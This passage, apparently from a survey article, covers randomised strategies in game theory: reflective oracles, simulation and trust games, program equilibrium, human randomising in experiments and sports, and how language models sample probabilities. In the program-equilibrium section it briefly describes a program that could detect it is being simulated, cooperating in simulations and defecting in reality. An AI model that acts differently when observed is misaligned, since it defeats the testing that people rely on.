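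Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with an offer designed to defeat prediction. The safe option pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that correctly knew both values would always prefer the option it wasn't going to choose, so no such agent can exist. But a boundedly rational inductive agent doesn't need to know what the risky option would have paid. The hypothesis that recommends the safe option and predicts a payoff of 1/2 is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent must eventually average at least 1/2, which it can do only by taking the safe option nearly every time.

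Many theories of learning instead require an agent to minimise regret, the amount by which the best single option would have beaten its actual choices. In this problem, a deterministic agent can't make its average regret approach zero, but an agent with an independent source of randomness can. Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality requires randomising for this purpose, partly because minimising regret can reduce the agent's actual rewards.

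A variant of the offer shows how. Suppose the environment can foresee only the probability x that the agent takes the risky option, and makes that option pay 1 with probability 1 − x. The agent's average reward is then

(1 − x) × 1/2 + x × (1 − x).

The agent's average payoff is highest at x = 1/4, where it is 0.5625. But always taking the risky option would then appear to yield 0.75, so the agent has some regret. The regret disappears only at x = 1/2, where the two options are equally good and the average payoff is 0.5.

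A program can meet the two conditions by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so one that has failed can always afford another test eventually. For example, the first hypothesis on the list might get 1/n in round n, which shrinks towards zero but adds up to an unlimited amount. If the hypotheses are all programs that run within some time limit, the agent needs more time than that limit, but only slightly more.

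The agents treat unpredictable digits as lotteries, much as a logical inductor does. When they choose between a known payoff and one equal to a distant binary digit of π, they learn to take the known payoff if it is above 1/2 and the digit if it is below.

When two of these agents play each other, they can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee with a pure strategy. In uneven matching pennies, this only restricts the row player's average winnings to between 0 and 1. For example, the agents could both show tails in one round out of ten and show different sides in the rest. The row player would then win 0.1 per round on average, well below the 2/3 it could guarantee with a mixed strategy.

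The agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each considers only its reward in the current round and makes no threats about later rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies with which the agents play each pure strategy converge to mixed equilibria. They have proved that some pairs of agents settle on something other than a mixed equilibrium, so convergence would have to depend on how the agents work.

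### The converse Lawvere problem

Garrabrant has also asked whether a collection of agents could include every continuous way of responding to its own members. Let a(x, y) be the probability that agent x cooperates when it meets agent y. The collection would be complete if, for every continuous function f that assigns a probability to each agent, some agent x in the collection had a(x, y) = f(y) for every agent y.

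William Lawvere's fixed-point theorem shows what such a collection would require. Choose any continuous function f from probabilities to probabilities, and consider the rule of cooperating with agent y with probability f(a(y, y)). If the collection is complete, some agent x follows this rule. When x meets a copy of itself,

a(x, x) = f(a(x, x)),

so f has a fixed point. If agents could only cooperate or defect for certain, f could swap the two and have no fixed point, so no complete collection could exist. If agents can mix, a function that swaps cooperation and defection has a fixed point at 1/2.

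By Brouwer's theorem, every such f has a fixed point. This removes Lawvere's obstacle but doesn't prove that a complete collection exists. The converse Lawvere problem is whether one exists. The agents in such a collection would need to be able to use any probability exactly, and they couldn't follow rules with sharp cut-offs, such as cooperating only with agents that cooperate at least half the time.

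### Exact oracles and limits compared

| | Can a program compute it? | Guarantee at a finite time | What players can reach | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracle | Only in the limit | Exact answers, given the oracle | Any Nash equilibrium | One shared oracle |
| Reflection principle | The existence proof gives no method | Certainty within any margin | Equilibrium beliefs in matching pennies | None |
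| Logical inductor | Yes | None for a given day | Beliefs only | None |
| Fixed-point decision theory | No algorithm yet | None | Probably only attracting fixed points | None required |
| Boundedly rational inductive agents | Yes | None for a given round | Almost anything better than the pure guarantees | None |

The lack of guarantees at finite times is a serious weakness, but computable approximations to a reflective oracle share it. Fallenstein and colleagues get a stronger result with an exact oracle, proving that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, whereas the theorem about boundedly rational inductive agents allows outcomes that leave a player well below her minimax value.

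Identical agents can also do worse without random answers. Two copies of a deterministic program with the same information can never win a prize for choosing differently, while copies that consult a reflective oracle, whose answers can be random, can win it half the time.

In uneven matching pennies, the row player could also use a logical inductor instead of a coin, showing heads on the days when it prices a self-referring sentence below one third of a dollar. Traders inside the market couldn't exploit the pattern. But an opponent with a faster computer could work out the day's price before she did and show the opposite side, just as he could if she used the digits of π.

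## Agents whose mixed strategy can be inspected or simulated

If the row player's program is deterministic, an opponent who can run it in advance learns which side she will show. If it tosses a coin that he can't predict, he learns only her probabilities. In a zero-sum game the coin protects her, as the minimax theorem shows. But when both players could gain from cooperating, a player may want the other to know exactly what she will do, and the ability to randomise unpredictably can leave both worse off.

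### Two kinds of simulation

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which Bob sends a robot to act for him and Alice can simulate it before she acts, which lowers her payoff by a fixed amount. In pure-strategy simulation, she learns which action the robot will take, including the result of any random draw. In mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only the robot's probabilities. In both cases, she then chooses her best response to what she has learned, breaking ties in Bob's favour.

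Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, and Bob's robot makes each move with probability one third. Pure-strategy simulation lets Alice win every time, but mixed-strategy simulation gives her no advantage. If Bob instead rolls a die himself and then sends one of three robots, each of which can make only one move, both kinds of simulation reveal the move. Alice can examine the robot but not Bob, so it matters whether the random draw happens before or after he sends it.

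### A trust game

Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, which he can use to make a profit of $40,000. If she trusts him, his robot can cooperate by splitting the profit or defect by stealing the loan. The table gives Alice's payoff first, in thousands of dollars.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does best to send a robot that defects, so Alice walks out and both get nothing.

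Now suppose Alice can pay 2 for pure-strategy simulation. If the robot always cooperated, she would save the 2 by trusting it blindly, and Bob would then want it to defect. But *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) found that games of this kind have an equilibrium in which both players mix and both do better than without simulation. With these numbers, the robot defects 2 per cent of the time, which makes simulation and blind trust each worth 17.6 to Alice. She simulates 80 per cent of the time and trusts blindly otherwise, so Bob expects 20 whether the robot cooperates or defects.

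Mixed-strategy simulation gives a very different result. If the robot cooperates with probability r, trusting it is worth

20r − 100(1 − r) = 120r − 100

to Alice. Suppose Bob intends to send a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, because Alice would still trust it after simulating. He can continue to lower r in this way. At 85 per cent, she only just recovers the 2 she paid. But she has already paid by the time she decides whether to trust the robot, so she will trust it as long as r is at least 100/120, or about 83.3 per cent. At that level Bob expects 33.3 when she trusts the robot, compared with 20 if it always cooperates.

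If Bob wants Alice to trust his robot after simulating it, he will therefore make it cooperate 83.3 per cent of the time, which makes trusting it worth exactly 0 to her. If he sends a robot that she won't trust after simulating, he does best to have it always defect, in case she trusts it without simulating. She doesn't recover the cost of simulating in either case, so she never simulates. Bob then has no reason to send anything but a robot that always defects, so Alice walks out.

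If Alice could see the robot's probabilities for free, the 83.3 per cent robot would be Bob's Stackelberg mixed strategy, the best mixture for him to commit to when she can see it. Committing to this mixture gains him 13.3 over the best commitment to a single action, just as committing to a mixture helps a player of uneven matching pennies whose opponent sees her probabilities. But if Alice has to pay even a little to see them, Bob's freedom to choose this mixture removes her reason to look. He would then do better if his robot couldn't randomise, or if she could predict its draws.

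Trust can collapse even if the robot can't randomise perfectly. With five fair coin flips, a robot can cooperate with probability 27/32. Trusting it is worth 1.25 to Alice, which is less than the cost of simulating. With four flips, the lowest probability of cooperation she would accept is 14/16, and trusting that robot is worth 5 to her. In one equilibrium, Bob sends this robot 98 per cent of the time and a defector otherwise, while Alice simulates 70 per cent of the time and trusts without simulating otherwise. Her expected payoff is 2.9 and his is 30. Having fewer coin flips can therefore make cooperation possible, and the lower the cost of simulating, the more flips the robot can have before trust collapses.

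### When Alice can offer partial trust

Mixed-strategy simulation becomes useful if Alice has a good alternative to trusting Bob fully. Kovařík and colleagues add a partial-trust option, in which she keeps her money somewhere safer but less profitable. Under this option, each player gets 10 if the robot cooperates, but if it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell whether she has chosen full or partial trust.

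Partial trust is worth 10r − 25(1 − r) = 35r − 25 to her. She prefers full trust only if

120r − 100 > 35r − 25,

which requires r to be above 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. (The paper prints this threshold as 88.3 per cent and the earlier one as 83.5 per cent, both slightly too high.) If Bob lowers r any further, a simulating Alice will switch to partial trust, and his expected payoff will fall from about 29 to 12. He therefore stops at 88.2 per cent, where trusting the robot is worth 5.9 to her, more than enough to cover the cost of simulating.

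In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2 per cent robot 92 per cent of the time and a defector otherwise. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and offers partial trust without simulating the rest of the time. The table shows the best equilibrium for both players in each case.

| | No simulation | Pure-strategy simulation | Mixed-strategy simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust or walking out | 0, 0 | 17.6, 20 | 0, 0 |
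| Partial trust also available | 0, 0 | 17.6, 20 | 3.4, 17.2 |

Kovařík and colleagues prove that a similar equilibrium exists in a large class of games with degrees of trust, if the simulation cost is low and Bob gains enough when Alice trusts him fully and his robot cooperates. Some lesser degree of trust must also offer Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does. Here she risks 25 to gain 10 under partial trust, and 100 to gain 20 under full trust. If she risked 50 under partial trust, it would be no better than tossing a coin to choose between full trust and walking out, and Bob could again reduce her expected payoff to zero.

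The robot must also be unable to see how much Alice trusts it. If it could, Bob could have it always defect against partial trust and cooperate 83.3 per cent of the time with full trust, and Alice would have no reason to simulate it. More generally, in any game where the robot sees Alice's choice before it acts and never gives a response when another would be better for both players, mixed-strategy simulation can't produce an equilibrium that is better for both.

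### Where simulation helps and where it harms

Alice may also gain from simulating if she doesn't know which of several plans Bob's robot will follow. Suppose the two must independently pick the same venture from a list, each venture is a trust game, and both would rather stay out than pick different ventures. Without simulation, both stay out. If their favourite ventures differ, and Bob does badly enough when Alice walks out of a venture, mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both. In it, Bob usually sends a robot for Alice's favourite venture but sometimes sends one for his own, and she sometimes simulates to find out which he sent.

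Mixed-strategy simulation can add these good equilibria, but it never removes an equilibrium of the original game. If Bob always sends the same robot in equilibrium, Alice already knows its probabilities and has no reason to simulate it. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium with a higher payoff than all the old ones for both players, for a given player, or for the two combined. A simple test that covers every game is therefore unlikely to exist.

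The ability to simulate can even harm the simulator. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* includes a game in which the simulated player has a dominant action, one that is best for him whatever the simulator does. Without simulation, he takes that action and the simulator gets a payoff of 2. With pure-strategy simulation, there is also an equilibrium in which he usually takes his other action, because a simulator who foresees it gives the response he prefers. In that equilibrium, the simulator gets less than 1.

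Pure-strategy simulation can also harm both players by leaving the simulated player no privacy. Suppose that after a successful deal Bob has to protect his profits with a password. If Alice can predict his random draws, she can work out the password and take the money, so he won't deal with her. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only that he chooses the password at random. Kovařík and colleagues add this password step to the partial-trust game, along with an option for Bob to stay out. In the resulting game, mixed-strategy simulation benefits both players but pure-strategy simulation doesn't.

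### Programs that read each other

Alice has difficulty in the trust game partly because she can't commit to a response. Once she has simulated the robot, she does whatever is best for her, and Bob takes advantage of this. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's code before acting, so both players commit themselves. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard and its formal development to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a program game.

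In one prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Suppose each submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, so each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so this is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove that players can achieve any payoffs they could get by mixing independently, as long as each gets at least their minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can hold them to.

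These programs are very fragile. An extra space, or the same rule written in a different order, is enough to make two of them defect against each other. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who has worked on alternatives, discusses this problem and says that researchers want more robust programs but usually don't define robustness formally.

One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If there were a proof that two copies of this program cooperate with each other, both would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove that a claim is true if provable can also prove the claim itself, so the copies do cooperate, without needing randomness. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be impossible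 to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network. Program games could nevertheless describe dealings between AI agents whose code others can read, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in such games.

### Using chance to end the regress

A program can simply run an opponent that it can't analyse. But two programs that run each other never finish, which is the regress that reflective oracles avoid. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a solution that works on an ordinary computer:

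1. With a small probability ε, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one, and do whatever it does.

When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run a fresh copy of the first, and so on. Each program has a probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain averages 1/ε programs. If ε is 0.1, the average is ten programs, and the chance of more than fifty is about 0.5%. The last program cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate.

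Suppose a player instead submits a program that defects with probability d. The opponent copies it with probability 1 − ε and therefore defects with probability (1 − ε)d. In this game, defecting always gains a player 1, and an opponent's defection always costs them 3. The player's net gain is

d − 3(1 − ε)d = −(2 − 3ε)d,

which is never positive if ε is at most 2/3. A player who always defects gets 1.3 when ε is 0.1, compared with 3 for cooperating.

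In Filan's interview, Oesterheld says it is unclear how severely a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time. His own program defects against such an opponent slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. Because its defections increase in proportion to the opponent's, the opponent can't profit by cooperating slightly less, the way Bob does against Alice.

The value of ε doesn't have to be exact, and the players don't have to choose the same one. However, each program in the chain needs a fresh draw. If a simulated program reused the draw that had led its caller to simulate, it would also simulate, and the chain would never end.

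A fixed limit on the number of simulations would end the regress without randomness, but it might also let a program detect whether it was being simulated, and so cooperate in simulations and defect in reality. Random stopping hides this information, because a program that makes its own draw has no information about how many others depend on its result. The chain of simulations resembles a repeated game in which the players never know which round is the last, and Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating.

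Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the program also cooperates with several very different programs, which search for proofs, and that each such pair is an equilibrium. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against it and all of them.

### Testing an opponent more than once

A program can also use several simulations to enforce honesty. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a player who has $3 and may keep it or send it to a partner. Sending it doubles the money to $6, and the partner can either return $4 or keep everything. Suppose the partner's program is fair with probability f, and the first player's program sends the money only if one simulation comes out fair. The partner then expects

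f × [2f + 6(1 − f)] = f(6 − 4f),

which is highest when f is 3/4. If the first player's program instead runs two simulations with independent draws and requires both to be fair, the partner expects f²(6 − 4f). This is highest when f is 1, so the partner does best to be fair every time.

The same method would work for Alice if she could commit to it. By the same calculation, if her program trusted Bob's robot only after it had cooperated in four independent simulations, Bob would do best to send a robot that always cooperated. Alice wouldn't need to predict the real robot's draw. Without the commitment, she would skip the tests once she expected the robot to cooperate, and Bob would again have a reason to send a defector.

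### Shared and private randomness

Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability that all the simulations finish is at most ε/(1 − ε). When ε is 0.1, that probability is at most 1/9.

They solve this by having each program first draw a time step, by counting how many numbers in a random sequence come before the first one below ε. If there are none, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs at every earlier step by giving them the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. The simulations always move towards step one, so they finish. Repeated simulations would still make the average running time infinite when ε is small, but a program can avoid this by storing and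 reusing results.

Programs that share the random sequence can reach any average payoffs available to players who coordinate their choices, as long as every player gets strictly more than their minimax value. Programs that each have only a private sequence cannot reach some of these payoffs.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difference with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate can defect and take 14, leaving nothing for those who cooperate, but at most two can succeed. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. The other two pirates therefore have to hire lawyers at the same time to deter defection.

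They can do so with a shared sequence because both see the same simulated history. A pirate could try to avoid detection by using private random numbers, but the others' programs can detect their use and punish her for it.

With private sequences, the first pirate can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout any one set of simulations. Each of the others then sees her defect in every simulation or in none, independently of the other pirate and of what she does in the real game. If they respond to defection by hiring lawyers, both do so only nine times in sixteen. Her expected payoff is

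9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. If they respond by defecting instead, she still expects about 10.66.

More elaborate programs can't solve the problem if they learn about one another only through simulation and always finish, whatever the others do. Cooper and colleagues show that each such program is effectively at a random time step and can detect only defections that occur at earlier steps. Suppose the first pirate defects only at late steps. To deter her, the second pirate must usually be at a later step than she is when she defects. But the second pirate could do the same, so the first must usually be at the later step when the second defects. No distribution of steps meets both requirements.

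Private randomness is enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. Each opponent's punishment then has the same effect whether or not the others punish at the same time, so the opponents don't need to coordinate.

Programs that cooperate through a shared sequence give up two parts of perfect randomisation, the independence and the secrecy of their draws. In uneven matching pennies, the players gain nothing by cooperating, because any outcome that gives one player more than the minimax value gives the other less. If the row player's program drew only on the shared sequence, the column player's program could read the same numbers, run the row player's program on them and show the opposite side.

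## How well people and language models randomise

Researchers infer how well people randomise from records of their choices, since people, unlike programs, have no code that can be read to find the probabilities they use. Researchers check whether a player takes each action as often as equilibrium requires, and whether each choice is independent of earlier ones. They can also ask how much an opponent could gain from any remaining pattern, and whether real opponents exploit it.

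### A card game in the laboratory

*Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games* (O'Neill, 1987) reports the best-known experiment. Two players each hold an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and each shows one card at the same time. The first player wins if both show the joker or if they show different number cards. Otherwise the second player wins. In the only equilibrium, each player shows the joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2, and the first player wins 40 per cent of the time. The winner of each round gets a nickel and the loser gets nothing, so the equilibrium is the same for anyone who prefers winning, however much they value the money.

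Twenty-five fixed pairs of subjects each played 105 rounds. O'Neill found that the average frequencies and the share of wins were almost exactly as predicted, but that individuals varied more than predicted. The first players showed the joker 36 per cent of the time on average and the second players 43 per cent, while individual rates ranged from 16 to 72 per cent. Over 105 rounds, a player who mixed correctly would usually show it between 31 and 49 per cent of the time.

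The subject at 72 per cent was easy to exploit. The opponent would have won 72 per cent of the rounds by showing the joker every time, at least until the subject noticed, but instead showed it in a third of the rounds and won 42 per cent.

Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed the data and found strong evidence that players' choices depended on their own earlier choices. Several players also responded to their opponents' past moves, which Brown and Rosenthal took as a sign that these players did not believe their opponents were playing the equilibrium. No player moved closer to equilibrium play with experience.

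Most of the dependence came from switching too often. One of the second players showed the joker in 52 rounds and a number card in 53, and switched between them 78 times. A random ordering of the same choices would have about 52 or 53 switches. If this player's number cards were equally likely and otherwise unpredictable, an opponent who expected a switch every time could have won about 62 per cent of the rounds, compared with the 44 per cent the real opponent won. In many experiments, psychologists have asked people to make up random sequences and found the same habit.

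Difficulty in randomising in their heads can't fully explain why people's play departs from equilibrium. *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis* (Shachat, 2002) tested whether subjects might know the right probabilities but be unable to randomise accordingly, by having them specify mixed strategies in O'Neill's game. Their choices still did not match the equilibrium.

These results count most clearly against the claims that players' draws are independent and unpredictable. When a player reacts to an opponent's last card, the opponent can influence what the player plays next. Quantal response could explain some of the wrong frequencies, but if its errors are independent from round to round, it can't explain the excessive switching. The experiments are weaker evidence on whether people can produce any probability they want, since it isn't clear that the subjects were aiming for 0.4.

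### Tennis serves

Experimental subjects have little time to learn a game and little money at stake, so Walker and Wooders studied professional tennis players in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001). The server aims nearly every first serve at one side or the other of the service court, and the receiver has to anticipate which. The table shows the server's chance of winning the point in a hypothetical example that Walker and Wooders based on typical results.

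| | Receiver expects left | Receiver expects right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve right | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the server serves left with probability 8/15 and the receiver guesses left with probability 2/3. The server then wins 65 per cent of points whether serving left or right.

In a real match, nobody knows these percentages or can observe what the receiver expects, so Walker and Wooders could not calculate the equilibrium frequencies. Instead, they tested whether servers won equally often when serving left and right. Their data came from ten matches, mostly finals of major tournaments. Since the percentages may depend on who is serving and from which side of the court, they divided the 3,026 serves into 40 records. Overall, servers won 64 per cent of points after serving left and 65 per cent after serving right.

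Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the test with 465,262 serves recorded by a ball-tracking system. From one side of the court, men won 65.0 per cent of points on first serves to the left and 64.7 per cent on first serves to the right. From the other side, they won 63.9 and 63.8 per cent. Women won 57.9 and 56.6 per cent from the one side, and 56.6 and 56.0 per cent from the other.

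The next table shows how many individual records failed each test at the 5 per cent level. At that level, about one record in twenty should fail by chance even if everyone plays the equilibrium.

| Records | Average choices per record | Unequal success rates | Too many or too few switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill's 50 subjects | 105 | 20% | 30% |
| Walker and Wooders, 40 records | 76 | 2.5% | 12.5% |
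| Gauriot and colleagues, men's first serves, 7,198 records | 31 | 5.1% | 9.9% |

Patterns are harder to detect in shorter records, so the last column can't be used to rank the groups by how well they randomise. But professionals clearly did better than O'Neill's subjects on success rates, and both groups switched too often.

Expertise also mattered among the professionals. Gauriot and colleagues found that success rates were equal when the receiver was a higher-ranked woman, but not when she was lower-ranked. Among men, higher-ranked servers switched less excessively. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men who play predictably are less likely to reach the top tournaments, because the serve matters more in the men's game.

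### What equal success rates show

Equal success rates for the server are evidence about how the receiver plays. In the example, if the receiver expects left two thirds of the time, independently of the serves, the server wins 65 per cent of points whether they toss a coin, alternate or always serve left. The test therefore doesn't show that servers randomise, deliberately or not. It doesn't show that receivers randomise deliberately either, because Harsanyi's private differences could produce the same frequencies.

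A small sample may also fail to reveal unequal rates. If receivers in the example expected left half the time, servers would win 68.5 per cent of points on the left and 61 per cent on the right. Walker and Wooders calculate that a test with 40 records would have a 58 per cent chance of detecting this difference. Gauriot and colleagues calculate that the chance would fall to 8.5 per cent if receivers expected left 60 per cent of the time. Their own test, with about 7,000 records, would have an 85 per cent chance of detecting receivers who expected left 65 per cent of the time instead of two thirds. The equality they found for men is therefore much stronger evidence than the original result.

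They also estimated that, after serving right, a man who uses both directions equally often will serve right again only 42 per cent of the time, and a woman 34 per cent. In the example above, a receiver who fully exploited the men's pattern could hold the server to about 62.9 per cent of points, compared with 64 per cent if the server used both directions equally often without a pattern. The receiver therefore gains only about one point in a hundred from switching that is easy to see in half a million serves.

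Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, argue that players make much larger mistakes than earlier tests found. They added serves aimed at the receiver's body and allowed the chance of winning to depend on the score and on the directions of the previous two first serves. Averages can hide these differences. Suppose a server wins 70 per cent of points after repeating a direction and 60 per cent after changing it, and repeats half the time. The server averages 65 per cent on both sides but could win more by repeating more often.

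For most of the elite tennis players in one study, tests rejected the hypothesis that every serve direction gave the same chance of winning. The study estimated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent by choosing the best direction every time. Small improvements on each point add up over a game, so a server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins about 62 per cent of service games.

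The estimate assumes that Djokovic would not adapt. Anderson and colleagues don't recommend the strategy, because it is deterministic and a receiver would eventually learn it. They also calculate mixed strategies that are harder to detect and still improve the server's chances. The size of the gain is less certain than the simple averages in the larger study, because estimating separate chances for so many situations requires a statistical model. Both findings can be true, because players may equalise their success rates on average while missing opportunities in particular situations.

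If Anderson and colleagues are right that a player's last serve affects how well the next one goes, some switching or repetition may be part of an equilibrium. Randomising would then have a drawback, because the draw would sometimes select a serve that the player was less ready to hit. Walker and Wooders's test of independence assumes that the last serve has no such effect.

### Penalty kicks and other sports

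A penalty kick is closer to the games in textbooks, because it ends at once and the kicker and goalkeeper choose at almost the same time. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) covers 1,417 kicks from professional football matches between 1995 and 2000. Kickers scored 80 per cent of them. They scored about 95 per cent of the time when the goalkeeper dived to the wrong side, and 55 or 71 per cent, depending on the side, when he dived to the correct one.

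Palacios-Huerta reports that players succeeded equally often with each choice and that successive choices were independent. He concludes that professionals can behave "perfectly randomly". According to Gauriot and colleagues, his individual tests covered 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least 30 kicks each, and only two kickers failed the test of equal success rates.

These tests can detect only large departures from equilibrium. If a kicker takes 40 penalties, half to each side, and scores about 80 per cent of them, his scoring rates for the two sides must differ by about 25 percentage points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. A kicker who takes 30 penalties in five years also averages only one every two months, usually against a different goalkeeper. If he barely remembers his last penalty, he is less likely to avoid repeating it than a tennis player who served a minute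 ago, so the long gaps may partly explain why kickers' choices are independent of their previous ones.

Combining players gives larger samples, but the combined scoring rates can differ between directions even if each kicker is equally successful in every direction he uses. This happens if better kickers choose one direction more often. Palacios-Huerta's table of choices and outcomes implies that kickers scored about 76 per cent of kicks to the goalkeeper's left, 82 per cent to his right and 87 per cent to the centre, but these differences don't refute equilibrium.

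Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) looked for predictions that would still hold under this kind of pooling. As Gauriot and colleagues recount, they studied 459 kicks from the top French and Italian leagues and confirmed, for example, that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do. In Palacios-Huerta's data, kickers aimed for the centre 7.5 per cent of the time and goalkeepers stayed there 1.7 per cent of the time. Chiappori and colleagues found only weak evidence of unequal success rates. Of 27 kickers with at least five kicks, five failed the test of equal success rates at the 10 per cent level, when about three should fail by chance.

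In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) observed the same opponents repeatedly by having junior footballers take penalties against one another on a pitch. The results were broadly consistent with equilibrium, even though the players were not professionals.

Even experts playing for high stakes do not always randomise well. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched between options too often. Kovash and Levitt roughly estimate that correcting these mistakes could gain a baseball team up to two wins a season and a football team more than half a win.

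It is also unclear whether the skill transfers to other games. In one experiment, professional footballers reportedly played the equilibrium in abstract laboratory games, but other researchers could not replicate the result, and Wooders argued that the original data did not support it.

The sports results suggest that experts can sometimes come close to the required frequencies and be hard to predict in a game they know well. These results don't show that experts can carry out any distribution they are given, or that they treat a mixture as one of their options. A goalkeeper, for example, may just be trying to guess correctly each time.

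### People who want to randomise

In an experiment that Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva published in 2017, subjects chose between lotteries, with no opponent trying to predict their choices. Some questions came up several times in a row. The experimenters told subjects about the repetition in advance, yet most gave different answers to the same question. Some also paid for a coin flip to choose for them.

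Forgetfulness can't explain why someone knowingly changes an answer a moment later. Indifference could explain the change, but not why anyone would pay for a coin flip to choose between the lotteries. A subject who pays appears to value the mixture more than either lottery alone, which violates the convexity condition in the Bayesian argument against randomising. If one of three repeated answers is picked at random for payment, a subject who chooses one lottery twice and the other once also creates a mixture, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

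However, the subject may be paying for another reason, such as to avoid a difficult decision or blame for a bad result. The coin would then be worth its price even if it didn't make the mixture of lotteries any better. The experiment supports the claim that people sometimes treat a mixture as an option, and it shows that randomising can have benefits of its own as well as drawbacks. It doesn't test whether people can randomise with a particular probability unaided or keep the result secret.

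### Language models

A language model calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Software then usually draws one at random using a pseudorandom generator. The system therefore has a source of chance, but it may not be able to choose actions with the probabilities a user asks for.

Suppose a prompt asks a model to answer "heads" with probability 1/3 and "tails" otherwise. If the model instead gives "heads" a probability of 0.9, about 900 of 1,000 separate conversations will produce heads. That frequency is wrong even if the draws are independent and nobody can predict any of them. Changing the random number generator's seed changes which conversations produce heads, but not the probability of heads.

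Raising a model's "temperature" setting flattens its probability distribution, and lowering it sharpens the distribution. If a model produces heads 90 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, it will do so 75 per cent of the time at 2 and almost 99 per cent of the time at 0.5. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word. But no positive temperature will make heads less likely than tails if heads was more likely to begin with.

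Asking a model for a hundred coin flips in one answer is a different test, because the model predicts each flip from text that includes the earlier ones. It can then switch between heads and tails too often or too rarely, even if the software makes a fresh random draw for every word. In an early study, Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 reproduced, and often exaggerated, the biases people show when they make up sequences of coin flips, while the older GPT-3.5 behaved more randomly. Newer models have replaced all three, so these results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a more capable model isn't necessarily a better randomiser.

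*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) proposes a change of prompt to reduce the bias, called verbalised rejection sampling. Ordinary rejection sampling draws candidates from a convenient distribution and keeps some of them. To get heads with probability 1/3 from a fair coin, a program can keep every tail, keep each head with probability 1/2, and toss again whenever it rejects a result. Heads then makes up

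(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3

of the results it keeps. In the verbalised version, the prompt describes the procedure in words and the language model decides whether to accept each candidate.

The model still needs some control over probabilities, because it has to accept heads half the time, but the procedure can shrink its errors. If the model keeps 60 per cent of heads instead of 50, and correctly keeps every tail, the final frequency of heads is 37.5 per cent instead of 33.3. An error of ten percentage points in the acceptance step therefore produces an error of about four in the result.

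A more direct solution is to let the model call a random number generator as a tool. The generator can supply heads with probability 1/3 to any practical accuracy, and the model only has to report the result or act on it. Including a fresh random number in the prompt works in a similar way. If the number is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300, the prompt can tell the model to show heads when the number is 100 or less. The model can follow this rule at a temperature of zero, because the randomness comes from the prompt. Both methods still depend on the model using the result it is given.

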